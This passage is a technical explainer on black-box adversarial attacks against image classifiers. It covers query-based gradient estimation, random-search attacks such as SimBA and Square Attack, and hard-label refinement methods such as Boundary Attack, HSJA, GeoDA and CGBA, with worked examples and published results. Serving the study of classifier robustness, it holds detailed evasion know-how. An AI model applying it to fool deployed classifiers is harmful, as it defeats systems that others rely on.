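Suppose an attacker measures 10,000 exact slopes on Inception v3, along perpendicular directions. By the square-root law, the estimate has a cosine similarity of √(10,000/268,203), or about 0.19, with the true gradient. If the attacker takes a sign step, and the entries of the gradient and the estimate are Gaussian, the step gains 19% as much as an exact FGSM step. That is about the same as keeping a random 19% of the signs, which is close to the level that Ilyas and colleagues tested. The calculation assumes that each slope takes one query, that the attacker has no prior and that the gradient doesn't change.

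The next table shows how far different estimates would move the picture along the gradient within each limit. The l-infinity column is for sign steps and assumes Gaussian entries.

| Exact slopes | Cosine similarity | Distance, l2 limit 5 | Distance, l-infinity limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.31 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.193 | 0.97 | 3.99 |

NES averaged 1,735 queries per success under the l-infinity limit, although 100 slopes would be enough if the boundary were flat and 0.37 away. That calculation is too optimistic because some images are further from the boundary than average and the loss curves over such a long step.

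Real attacks also don't measure thousands of slopes at one point. Under the l2 limit, Ilyas and colleagues gave NES only ten queries per gradient estimate. If those form five pairs, a single estimate has a cosine similarity of about 0.004 with the gradient, an angle of about 89.75 degrees. NES still fooled Inception v3 on about two-thirds of images.

It could do so because the useful parts of the steps add up faster than the errors. Suppose the attacker takes 100 steps of equal length, each with a similarity of 0.004 to the gradient. Together they move the picture 0.4 step lengths along the gradient. The sideways errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras's theorem the whole perturbation is only about ten step lengths long. Its similarity to the gradient is therefore 0.04, ten times that of a single estimate. A sequence of estimates that each use a few directions is thus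 about as good as one estimate that uses the same total number of directions.

This works even if the gradient changes direction between steps. Each step raises the loss according to the gradient at the picture's current position, so a later change in direction doesn't undo the earlier gains. The attack slows down only if the loss becomes flatter.

Successful NES attacks under the l2 limit averaged 2,938 queries, or 1,469 pairs. By the square-root law, that many directions give a similarity of 0.074, so a perturbation of length 5 moves the picture 0.37 along the gradient. This is close to the white-box attack's mean distance, closer than we should expect from a rough calculation based on an average that excludes failures. Still, it shows how attacks can succeed with tiny similarities, because the allowed perturbation was more than 13 times as long as the white-box one.

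### Attacks that estimate no gradient

Some of the best score-based attacks never estimate a gradient. In 2026, Chen and colleagues adapted six score-based attacks to an image generator. They class four as estimating a gradient or its signs and the other two, SimBA and Square Attack, as random search. Both random-search attacks try a change to the picture, query the model and keep the change if it helps.

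SimBA draws its changes from a set of perpendicular directions, such as single coordinates. It tries a small step one way along a direction, and the opposite step if the first doesn't help. On the three-coordinate classifier, where z is 0.4 at the start and has to fall below zero, an attack with steps of 0.1 might go as follows:

1. Raising x₃ increases z to 0.45, so the attacker lowers x₃ instead. This reduces z to 0.35.
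2. Raising x₁ increases z to 0.65, so the attacker lowers x₁ instead. This reduces z to 0.05.
3. Raising x₂ reduces z to −0.05, and the label changes.

After five queries, not counting the one at the starting point, the attacker has made exactly the FGSM perturbation, (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

If the loss is linear, SimBA moves by the same amount along every direction it tries, with the sign that raises the loss. After T directions, its perturbation is the step size times Σ sign(βᵢ)uᵢ. This sum is the one-bit estimate that Sign-OPT uses, so SimBA's perturbation is in effect an estimate of the gradient. Its similarity to the gradient therefore follows the one-bit law, √(2T/(πd)). SimBA takes 1.5 queries per direction on average, so it needs about 2.4 times as many queries as forward differences to reach the same similarity, but every SimBA query also tests a picture that might already fool the model.

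Square Attack is harder to explain in this way because it makes large changes. Under an l-infinity limit, it starts by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raising or lowering the colour values by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour in it to ε above or below its value in the original picture, and keeps the change if the model's margin for the correct class shrinks. The version for l2 limits adds pairs of neighbouring squares with opposite signs, each strongest at its centre.

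*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, reports that Square Attack failed less often than the bandit attack and SignHunter on three ImageNet classifiers and used significantly fewer queries. On MNIST and CIFAR10, its success rate was similar to that of white-box PGD. Square Attack also did better in the 2022 comparison with ZO-signSGD.

These results count against using queries to estimate the gradient explicitly, at least under an l-infinity limit, but they are compatible with the argument about slight majorities. Square Attack also uses one coarse answer per query, which is whether a change helped. Its advantage probably comes from the changes it proposes. Mahmood and Rathbun point out that squares have a particularly strong effect on convolutional networks, so a random square is likely to change the loss more than random noise of the same size. Squares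 therefore act as a prior, like the tiles of the bandit attack. Like SignHunter, Square Attack measures the loss at the full perturbation.

Chen and colleagues allowed all six attacks the same maximum number of queries at each step of the image generator. They then used one extra query per step to find the classifier's second choice of class, and steered the generator towards that class. This lowered the average accuracy of eleven classifiers by a further 4.1 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the attack. Knowing a promising direction thus helped the random-search attacks as well as the estimators. However, these attacks have no fixed limit on how much the pixels change, so we can learn little from these tests about small perturbations.

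### How few queries could any attack need?

A successful attack gives an upper limit on the number of queries needed. Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for lower limits that apply to every attack in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacker sees only labels but has unlimited computing power, and knows the distribution of the data, the correct label of every input and the algorithm that trained the classifier. The attacker doesn't know the training examples or the random choices made in training. After q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a small perturbation to every input. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the best possible rule for that classifier.

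The proof counts answers. With two classes, q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let s be the largest share of possible trained classifiers on which any single rule succeeds. An attacker who wants to fail with probability at most κ then needs at least

log₂((1 − κ)/s)

queries. If no rule works on more than one in a million classifiers and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20. The bound is high only when training could have produced many different decision boundaries that require different perturbations.

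Głuch and Urbanke worked out how many queries an attacker needs against two kinds of classifier on artificial data. The first is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its data lie on two parallel line segments in a plane, one for each class. To come close enough to the maximum damage, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. This is because each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples nearby, so an attacker who queries one place learns nothing about the boundary elsewhere. They conjecture that the same holds in higher dimensions. The second is a neural network with a quadratic activation function, trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres. For this network, the bound on the number of queries is proportional to the dimension d.

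A bound proportional to d does not contradict attacks that fool ImageNet models with a few hundred queries, because the queries are counted differently. Głuch and Urbanke count all the queries an attacker makes before committing to perturbations for the whole distribution of inputs. SignHunter's average of 579 queries is for one picture, so attacking 1,000 pictures that way takes more than half a million. An attacker who learned one direction that worked on every input could reuse it without further queries, and Bubeck and colleagues found such a direction in their random ReLU networks. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that linear classifiers and neural networks may be far less secure than nearest-neighbour classifiers against an attacker with few queries.

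## How is an estimated gradient used to make a perturbation smaller?

Many of the attacks in the last section stop as soon as the model gives a wrong answer. Refinement starts from that misclassified input, which often looks nothing like the original. Most refinement methods come from the hard-label setting, where an attacker has to begin with a large perturbation.

### Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first method of this kind that worked on ImageNet classifiers. For an untargeted attack, they replace every colour value with a random number from 0 to 255, and draw again if the model still gives the right answer. Boundary Attack then repeats three steps:

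1. Move a short way in a random direction, and adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before.
2. Query the model. If the wrong label has gone, go back and try another direction.
3. Otherwise, take a small step straight towards the original and query again, keeping the step only if the model is still fooled.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it goes. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways steps, about half of those steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer succeed and lengthens it when half or more do. It adjusts the forward step the same way, and ends when that step is close to zero.

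Boundary Attack found perturbations about as short as those of white-box attacks, but slowly. Averaged over 20 images on a ResNet-50, it made 1.2 million queries, while Carlini and Wagner's attack ran the network 16,000 times forwards and 16,000 times backwards. High-dimensional geometry explains why random steps achieve so little. Let D be the length of the current perturbation, D₀ the shortest possible length, and K their ratio, D/D₀. If the boundary is flat, the best move along a random sideways direction shortens the perturbation by an average fraction of about

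(K² − 1) / (2d)

For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is 0.03% when the perturbation is ten times as long as necessary and 0.001% when it is twice as long as necessary.

Boundary Attack also discards information. About half of its sideways steps fail by design, and it uses those failures only to adjust the step length. But each failure gives one bit of information about the boundary. Near a flat boundary, if a step along u stops the image from being misclassified, a step along −u would have kept it misclassified. HSJA, Chen and colleagues' attack, uses both the failures and the successes.

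### HSJA's loop

HSJA estimates the boundary's normal by averaging random directions with signs taken from the model's answers. Each round uses this estimate as follows:

1. Search between the current adversarial input and the original for a point on the boundary.
2. Estimate the normal there.
3. Step from the boundary point along the estimate, into the region where the model is wrong. In round t, the first step to try has length D/√t. If it loses the wrong label, halve it until it doesn't.
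4. Start the next round from this new input.

The step in the third stage moves the input further from the boundary and usually further from the original too. The next binary search makes the perturbation smaller by moving back toward the original along a different line, which meets the boundary at a point closer to the original.

An example of one round in two dimensions shows this. The classifier from the section on labels has the margin S = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the original input is (0, 0). The nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.2), at a distance of 0.447. The attack in this example is targeted. The target class covers the region where S is positive and x₂ is at most 1.5, and a third class lies above that.

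- The attacker starts from (0, 1.4), which has the target label. Binary search finds the boundary at (0, 1), so D = 1.
- The estimated normal is (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity to the true one is 0.89.
- A step of length 1 leads to (0.6, 1.8), in the third class. Half that step leads to (0.3, 1.4), which has the target label.
- Binary search from there towards the original finds the boundary at (0.15, 0.7), and D is now 0.716.

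In this example, the estimate was good. On an ImageNet picture, the first estimate has a similarity of about 0.02, and a long step along it can make the perturbation longer. Let s be the length of the step divided by D, and c the similarity of the estimate. On a flat boundary, the new distance is about

D · √(1 + s²) / (1 + scK)

Nearly all of the step goes sideways, which increases the numerator. A small part goes along the true normal, which increases the denominator, and that part matters more when K is large. With c = 0.021 and s = 1, as in the first round, a perturbation 100 times as long as necessary shrinks by more than half, but one ten times as long as necessary grows by 17%. HSJA would keep the perturbation that grew, because it checks only that it still fools the model.

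HSJA therefore shortens its steps and improves its estimates with each round, using 100√t queries for the estimate in round t. In round 16, c is about 0.041 and s starts at 0.25, so a perturbation ten times as long as necessary shrinks by 6%.

To minimise the l-infinity norm, HSJA steps along the sign of the estimated gradient. Chen and colleagues chose signs because they made the attack converge faster in practice. HSJA then searches back towards the original by limiting how far each coordinate may be from its original value, rather than by moving along a straight line. It uses binary search to find the smallest limit at which the model is still fooled.

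### What the convergence theorem covers

Chen and colleagues prove that the l2 version converges if the attacker has exact gradients. They measure progress by the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient of S at the boundary point. In the two-coordinate example, this cosine rose from 0.45 to 0.62 in one round. It equals 1 when the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, as it must at the nearest point of a smooth boundary. If the step in round t has length D/t^q, with q between ½ and 1, the theorem states that

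1 − cosine ≤ C · t^(q−1)

for some constant C. With q = 0.6, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to 1/t^0.4, so reducing it to a tenth takes about 316 times as many rounds. The proof also assumes that there are two classes, that S is smooth, and that its gradient never becomes very small on the boundary.

The theorem doesn't cover the attack as people run it, because that attack uses estimated gradients and its steps of D/√t correspond to q = ½, just outside the permitted range. Meeting the boundary at a right angle also doesn't guarantee that a perturbation is the shortest, because a curved boundary can have several points where this happens. When Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on one image, the runs ended at two different perturbations of similar length.

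### Descending the boundary distance

OPT and Sign-OPT update a direction θ instead of a point. They move θ against the estimated gradient of the boundary distance r(θ). Because r is a length, the attacker can try several step sizes and keep the one that gives the shortest distance.

In the two-coordinate example, the direction (0, 1) has a boundary distance of 1, and the gradient of r there is (−2, 0). A step size of 0.25 changes the direction to (0.5, 1) and reduces the distance to 0.559. A step size of 1 gives (2, 1), which points along the true normal and has the minimum distance, 0.447. A step size of 2 gives (4, 1) and a distance of 0.458, so the attacker goes back to a step size of 1.

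HSJA does almost the same thing. It steps from the boundary point along the estimated normal and then searches back towards the original, which amounts to adding a multiple of the normal to the current direction and measuring the new boundary distance. The main difference is how HSJA chooses the multiple. It sets the multiple in advance and halves it only if the point it steps to no longer has the wrong label. An attacker who measures the distance for several multiples uses more queries but can avoid steps that make the perturbation longer.

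### GeoDA: treating the boundary as flat

If the boundary is a flat plane, the shortest path to it from the original image is along the normal. The attacker can therefore estimate the normal at any boundary point, return to the original image and move in the estimated direction. *GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) bases an attack on this flat approximation, citing evidence that the boundaries of deep networks curve very little near ordinary images. For the l-infinity norm, the attacker instead moves along the sign of the estimate.

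In the two-coordinate example, moving from the original along the estimate (0.6, 0.8) reaches the boundary at (0.3, 0.4), a distance of 0.5. HSJA's round with the same estimate ended at a distance of 0.716.

Real boundaries curve, so the normal at a distant boundary point may differ from the normal at the nearest one. GeoDA therefore repeats the estimate at each new boundary point. Rahmati and colleagues prove that, with unlimited queries, the excess of the perturbation's size over the shortest distance r falls by a constant factor λ per iteration in the long run. The theorem requires the boundary's curvature κ to satisfy κr < 1, so the boundary's radius of curvature must be larger than r.

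With a limited number of queries, the attacker has to decide how many to use in each iteration. Later iterations need more, because errors in early estimates shrink along with the rest of the excess distance. In the bound that Rahmati and colleagues derive, the error due to limited queries is proportional to

Σ λ^(−i) · rᵢ / √Nᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of queries in iteration i and rᵢ is the distance at that point. One more query in iteration i reduces this error by an amount proportional to λ^(−i)/Nᵢ^1.5, if the distances rᵢ are similar. The best division makes that reduction equal across iterations, so the number of queries grows by a factor of λ^(−2/3) each time.

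Rahmati and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 after trials on ten images, which makes each batch of queries about 1.4 times as large as the one before. With 70 queries in the first iteration and 20,000 in total, the attack has 14 iterations, and the last uses about 5,900 queries. HSJA's batches grow much more slowly, so it spreads 20,000 queries over about 42 iterations and uses about 650 for the last estimate.

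GeoDA's weakness is that each new perturbation depends only on the latest estimate. Under the one-bit law, an estimate from 5,900 queries on a 224-by-224 image has a similarity of about 0.16 if the random directions cover the whole space. On a flat boundary, the perturbation would then be about 6.4 times as long as necessary. Using all 20,000 queries in one iteration would reduce that to 3.4 times, so dividing the queries makes sense only if the boundary is curved. A single iteration did worst in Rahmati and colleagues' tests, which suggests that curvature over the initial distance did more harm than the loss of accuracy from dividing the queries.

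Moving in a straight line from the original can also fail completely in a targeted attack, because the line may never enter the target class. GeoDA therefore supports only untargeted attacks, where moving far enough in almost any direction eventually changes the label.

### Searching the plane of the perturbation and the normal

The current perturbation is also an estimate of the normal. On a flat boundary, its cosine similarity to the true normal is D₀/D, which is often higher than that of a fresh estimate from a few hundred queries. Several attacks combine the two directions by searching for the best direction in the plane they span through the original.

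Ma, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks*, start from HSJA's step and observe that stepping along the gradient isn't the best move, even when the gradient is exact. Suppose the attacker can safely move a distance R from the boundary point in any direction on the far side of the boundary. The points within reach form a hemisphere. If the boundary is flat, the best point on the hemisphere is where a line from the original just touches it, because this line makes the widest angle with the current perturbation. In more than two dimensions, there are infinitely many such tangent points, and the best is the one furthest from the boundary, which lies in the plane of the perturbation and the boundary's normal. Ma and colleagues derive a formula for this point, so finding it takes no extra queries.

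With R = 0.5 in the two-coordinate example, the tangent point is (0.433, 0.75). Searching from there back towards the original gives a distance of 0.536, while an HSJA step of the same length would give 0.615 even with the exact normal. For curved boundaries, Ma and colleagues replace the hemisphere with half of an ellipsoid, which places the tangent point further from the boundary.

The tangent point depends on the choice of R. Reza, Rahmati and colleagues (2023), in *CGBA*, remove this setting by searching along a curve. They draw a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original to the current boundary point, on the side towards which the estimated normal points. A point on it in a direction at angle φ to the current perturbation is at a distance of

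D · cos φ

from the original, so every step along the semicircle makes the perturbation shorter. The attacker tries angles of 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on until the wrong label disappears, then repeatedly halves the interval between the current boundary point, at 0°, and the first angle that did not fool the model.

If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the boundary point in the plane that is nearest to the original. By Thales's theorem, lines from any point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter meet at a right angle. At the crossing, one of these lines runs along the boundary to the old boundary point. The other runs to the original, so it is perpendicular to the boundary within the plane.

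The two-coordinate attacker finds that the model is fooled at 45°, at the point (0.5, 0.5), but not at 67.5°, at (0.354, 0.146). Repeatedly halving the interval between these angles leads to 63.4° and the point (0.4, 0.2), the boundary point nearest the original input. The search succeeds despite the wrong estimate of the normal because two dimensions contain only one plane. With more coordinates, the estimate determines which plane the attacker searches, but its angle within that plane no longer matters.

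That tolerance is useful because the angle can be badly wrong. In *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, Sun (2025) re-estimated the normal within the plane during attacks on a CIFAR10 classifier. The first estimate was off by about 48° when the attack began with batches of 10 queries, and by about 38° when it began with batches of 40.

Tangent Attack's tangent point also lies on this semicircle, because a tangent meets the radius at a right angle. Tangent Attack uses R to choose this point and then returns to the original in a straight line, while CGBA follows the semicircle to the boundary.

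Searching the plane also removes HSJA's risk of making the perturbation longer. In the earlier example, with an estimate of similarity 0.021 and a perturbation ten times as long as necessary, HSJA's first step lengthened the perturbation by 17%, whereas the best direction in the same plane shortens it by 2%. While the perturbation is far from its minimum, each search adds about c² to the squared similarity between the perturbation and the normal, so the gains from poor estimates add up over the rounds. GeoDA loses this benefit because it starts again from the latest estimate.

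When the boundary curves sharply, the semicircle may cross it far from the best point in the plane. Reza and colleagues report that this is common in targeted attacks. Sun's curvature estimates were also higher for targeted attacks at every distance tested, on CIFAR10 and ImageNet. CGBA-H, the version for such cases, starts at the angle of the estimated normal and halves it until it finds a point on the semicircle that fools the model. It then searches along the straight line from that point to the original image, much as Tangent Attack does. Reza and colleagues also found that targeted attacks did considerably better when they tried a few pictures of the target class and started from the one with the closest boundary point.

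Sun models the boundary in the plane as a circle through the last two boundary points. The circle's closest point to the original image depends on its curvature, so the attacker searches along the path this point traces as the curvature changes. The search takes extra queries, and the attack skips it when the curvature seems low. In targeted attacks on ImageNet images with 1,000 queries, the mean perturbation was only about 2% shorter than CGBA-H's.

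*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) uses another rule to choose a direction in the plane. It mixes the current direction with the estimated normal and gradually increases the normal's weight, k. The boundary distance first falls and then rises, and binary search finds the weight, k_bridge, at which the distance returns to its starting value. The attack then uses two-thirds of k_bridge, which Wang and colleagues observed to be nearly optimal.

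On a flat boundary, the distance is symmetrical about the best direction, so that direction would lie halfway in angle between the current direction and the bridge. Two-thirds may therefore reflect curvature or the way the weights translate into angles. The exact fraction matters little, because for small angles and a flat boundary, going two-thirds of the way still gives eight-ninths of the largest possible reduction. TtBA also tries to detect when the search is stuck at a local minimum and move it elsewhere.

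### Refining without a gradient estimate

The semicircle search works in any plane that contains the current perturbation, so an attacker can skip the gradient estimate and choose the second direction at random, as Maho and colleagues' SurFree attack does. This saves the queries that CGBA uses to estimate the normal, but a random plane contains a much smaller component of the normal than CGBA's plane does.

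On a flat boundary, a random direction adds about 1/d to the squared similarity between the perturbation and the normal. By the square-root law, an estimate from q one-bit answers adds about 2q/(πd), or 0.64/d per query. Searching random planes is therefore more efficient only if each search takes fewer than about 1.6 queries on average. A search normally takes more, because the attacker doesn't know which side of the perturbation to try first and also has to locate the crossing.

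Reza and colleagues dispute SurFree's claim that skipping the estimate of the normal saves queries, and CGBA outperformed SurFree in their experiments. In later ImageNet tests on a convolutional network and a transformer, SurFree was ahead of HSJA after 2,000 queries but behind it after 10,000. HSJA may start slowly because its step lengths are fixed, whereas the rough comparison assumes that the attacker makes the best use of each estimate.

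*Triangle Attack* (2021) describes another attack that searches random planes. The original, the current adversarial example and the next one form a triangle. By the law of sines, the longer of two sides lies opposite the larger angle, so the new perturbation is shorter than the old one whenever the angle at the next adversarial example is larger than the angle at the current one.

Suppose the angles are 40° at the original, 50° at the current example and 90° at the new point. The new perturbation is then sin 50°/sin 90°, or 0.77, times as long as the old one. This triangle puts the new point on SurFree's semicircle, but Triangle Attack can also use other angles. It searches for one angle and adjusts another as the attack goes on, until the new point fools the model. It doesn't have to return to the boundary between rounds, because any adversarial example can serve as a corner. To improve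 its chances, it chooses its planes from low-frequency patterns.

### ARS-OPT: adding momentum

The methods so far move according to the latest estimate and forget the earlier ones, except for what the current perturbation preserves. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, keep Sign-OPT's estimator but add momentum, which carries over part of the earlier movement. Their attack, ARS-OPT, adapts Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard way to speed up optimisation. It keeps two directions, the current one θ and a second one m that accumulates past updates. Each update has three steps:

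1. Form a look-ahead direction between the two, θ̃ = (1 − α)θ + αm.
2. At θ̃, combine q one-bit answers into a vector v of length 1, and measure the slope β of the boundary distance along v.
3. Set θ to θ̃ − (β/L)v, and m to m − (ζ/α)·F·βv.

Here L limits how fast the gradient of r can change, and α and ζ control the momentum. The vector βv is the part of the true gradient that lies along v. On average it points the right way but is too short by a factor of

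F = d / (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)

With 200 directions on a 224-by-224 image, F is about 1,180. Multiplying by F gives an estimate whose average is exactly the true gradient, and the proof requires such an estimate for updating m. As the attack continues, α falls and each estimate moves m further. Consistent movements accumulate in m while random errors partly cancel. The attacker measures the next gradient in the direction the search seems to be heading.

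Xu and colleagues prove that the expected gap between r and its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/T², where T is the number of updates. For Sign-OPT, they prove a rate of (ln T)/T, which is much slower for large T. The faster rate applies only to an idealised version of the attack, and only if r is smooth and convex. Convex means that the value of r halfway between two directions is never above the average of its values at those directions.

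The boundary distance r doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption even when the boundary is flat, because r depends only on a vector's direction. In the two-coordinate example, r is 0.447 at (2, 1) and 1 at (0, 20). At their midpoint, (1, 10.5), r is 0.84, which is higher than the average of the two values, 0.72. The same construction shows that no nonconstant function that depends only on direction is convex.

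The constants in the theorem are also large. Even with the best settings, the bound cannot guarantee that the excess has halved before about 2F updates. For the 224-by-224 image, that is about 2,400 updates, or nearly half a million queries for the one-bit answers alone. An attacker limited to 10,000 queries can make fewer than 50 such updates.

The case for momentum therefore depends on experiments, and the results were mixed. In untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT's mean perturbation was 27% shorter than Sign-OPT's on a Swin Transformer but 6% longer on Inception-v4. Its advantage was clearer in targeted attacks, where its perturbations after 20,000 queries were 65% shorter on the transformer and 22% shorter on Inception-v4. Xu and colleagues think looking ahead makes the attack less likely to get stuck in local minima.

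## Do coarse estimates reach the smallest perturbation?

If the decision boundary is flat, the l2 distance to it along a given direction is the smallest distance divided by the cosine similarity between that direction and the boundary's normal. A similarity of 0.9 gives 1.11 times the smallest distance, and 0.5 gives twice the smallest distance. With 200 one-bit answers on a 224-by-224 image, the similarity is only about 0.03, so the perturbation is about 33 times as long as the smallest one, though it may still fit within a generous limit on perturbation size. Testing more directions at the same point can raise the similarity to at most 0.80, the maximum for one-bit estimates from perpendicular directions, which leaves the perturbation 1.25 times as long as the smallest one.

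Under the l-infinity norm, the distance an attacker has to move depends on w, the share of the gradient's total magnitude that belongs to coordinates with the wrong sign. If the boundary is flat, the attacker reaches it at 1/(1 − 2w) times the smallest possible distance. A sign vector with w = 40% often fools a model within a generous limit, but it has to move five times the minimum distance to reach the boundary. To come within 11% of the minimum, the attacker has to reduce w to 5%.

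### Combining many estimates

An attacker who keeps refining does better, because the current perturbation preserves part of what earlier estimates revealed. Let φ be the angle between the current perturbation and the normal, and let ψ be the angle between a fresh estimate and the normal. Scale both vectors so that each has a part of length 1 along the normal. Their sideways parts, which are pure error, then have lengths tan φ and tan ψ. If the errors are independent, the sideways parts are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions. Mixing the two vectors with weights w and 1 − w keeps the part along the normal at 1 and gives a squared sideways part of

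w² tan²φ + (1 − w)² tan²ψ

The best choice of w leads to a simple rule. Since c = cos ψ, it is

1/tan²φ_new = 1/tan²φ + c²/(1 − c²)

Each round therefore adds the same amount to 1/tan²φ if c is constant. With a similarity of 0.03, the perturbation falls from 33 times the minimum to 10.6 times after ten estimates, 3.5 times after a hundred and 1.45 times after a thousand.

With small batches of one-bit answers, c² is about 2/(πd) times the number of answers in the batch. After Q answers in total, the length of the perturbation divided by the minimum is then

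√(1 + πd/(2Q))

| Length relative to the minimum | Answers needed, 224-by-224 image | Answers needed, CIFAR10 image |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,400 | 49 |
| 5 | 9,900 | 200 |
| 2 | 79,000 | 1,600 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 million | 23,000 |
| 1.01 | 11.8 million | 240,000 |

Shrinking the perturbation takes more queries as it nears the minimum. On the ImageNet picture, about 7,500 queries are enough to go from ten times the minimum to five times, but going from twice the minimum to 1.1 times takes over a million. The number of queries also grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so the ImageNet picture needs 49 times as many as the CIFAR10 picture.

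This idealised calculation assumes that the boundary is flat, that every answer is right, that the attacker finds the best mix each round and that finding the boundary again takes no queries. An attacker who draws random directions from the whole space should do worse than the table shows, while one with a good prior can do better.

### HSJA's distances in 2019

Chen and colleagues measured how far HSJA's perturbations had shrunk at three query counts, using 1,000 correctly classified images from CIFAR10 and 100 from ImageNet. The table gives median l2 norms.

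| Data, network and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet, untargeted | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet, targeted | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

On ImageNet, a norm of 0.84 means a typical change of about half a grey level out of 255 in each colour value, and a norm of 10.95 means about seven levels. The untargeted attack behaved much as the calculation predicts. The median fell by 7.45 between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, then by only another 1.46 over the next 15,000. HSJA had nearly stopped improving on MNIST by then, but on ImageNet it was still improving after 25,000 queries, when the test ended.

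The formula also suggests that after 20,000 one-bit answers in the whole space, a perturbation should still be at least 3.6 times as long as the smallest one on ImageNet, but only 1.11 times on CIFAR10. If HSJA had matched this bound, the smallest ImageNet perturbation would typically have had a norm of about 0.23. The formula would then give a median norm of 3.6 after 1,000 queries, well below the 9.75 that HSJA reached. Either HSJA started much more slowly than an ideal attack, or the boundary was not flat over such long distances.

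Chen and colleagues also compared HSJA with white-box attacks. On CIFAR10 the comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack is fair, because both attacks were targeted. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had a mean l2 norm of 0.33, and HSJA reached a similar distance after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. By 20,000 queries HSJA's median distance was 0.21, well below the white-box mean. Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with a mean, since a few difficult images raise a mean more than a median. A white-box attack does not always find the smallest perturbation either, so its result is not a lower bound.

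On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues compared Carlini and Wagner's targeted white-box attack, which had a mean distance of 0.96, with untargeted HSJA. Untargeted HSJA reached a comparable distance after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but untargeted attacks are much easier. After 20,000 queries, targeted HSJA still had a median distance of 10.95, about 11 times the white-box distance. They acknowledge that targeted HSJA could not match the white-box attacks within 25,000 queries.

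### How short is the shortest?

Nobody knows the smallest perturbation for a typical image and a large network. A minimum-norm attack searches for it, but the distance it returns is only an upper bound, because the attack may miss a shorter perturbation. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore run many white-box attacks on each image and keep the shortest perturbation that any of them finds. They call the set of these distances the attack frontier.

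For the l2 norm, they ran six attack methods with exact gradients. Each run took up to 500 steps, or 1,000 forward or backward passes. They repeated runs from random starting points where the method allowed it, and also ran targeted attacks towards each of the nine most likely wrong classes. From these runs they built an ensemble that uses 12,000 passes per image. They chose its members on 17 models and tested it on 13 others.

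The measure of success compares the ensemble's average distance with the frontier's. A score of 100% means that the ensemble matched the frontier, and scores on the 13 test models ranged from 98.4% to 99.95%. These percentages make the remaining gap look smaller than it is, because the score divides the excess distance by the difference between the largest and average frontier distances. If the average were 1 and the largest 5, a score of 99% would mean perturbations about 4% longer than the frontier's.

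Exact gradients alone were not enough to reach the frontier, because an attacker who has them still has to search from several places. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, left 20.3% of the images correctly classified under an l2 limit of 3. The ensemble left only 15.5%, so AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples within the limit for at least 4.8% of the images. The ensemble uses 8,700 of its 12,000 passes for random restarts and runs that target particular classes.

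The frontier is the best reference available, but it doesn't directly measure HSJA's shortfall. Scionis and colleagues tested only models that their makers had tried to harden, while the HSJA distances above are for ordinary models. Their pool of attacks also includes no black-box ones, though they note that anyone could add some, because the frontier needs only a distance for each image.

### ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT

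Xu and colleagues report more recent black-box distances on 1,000 ImageNet images. Their momentum-based attack, ARS-OPT, has two variants. One makes its random directions by enlarging random images of 56 by 56 pixels. The other, PARS-OPT, adds gradients from surrogate models and weights each by its measured slope, as Prior-OPT does. The table gives mean l2 norms after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones. The last two attacks in the table don't estimate gradients.

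| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Swin Transformer, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin Transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 11.65 | 10.64 | 19.52 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 9.90 | 16.28 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 7.21 | 12.69 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, small-picture directions | 3.92 | 3.99 | 7.38 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 3.23 | 12.32 | 6.90 |
| Evolutionary Attack | 10.84 | 15.74 | 15.61 | 16.56 |
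| SurFree | 13.82 | 13.06 | 23.15 | 18.73 |

These figures are not comparable with those from 2019, because the networks differ, Inception-v4 takes larger images, and a mean gives more weight to difficult images. HSJA's untargeted mean of 11.65 after 10,000 queries is far above the median of 2.30 it had reached on a ResNet-50 after 5,000. Within the table, the best variant in each column cut the mean norm by 62% to 74% compared with HSJA.

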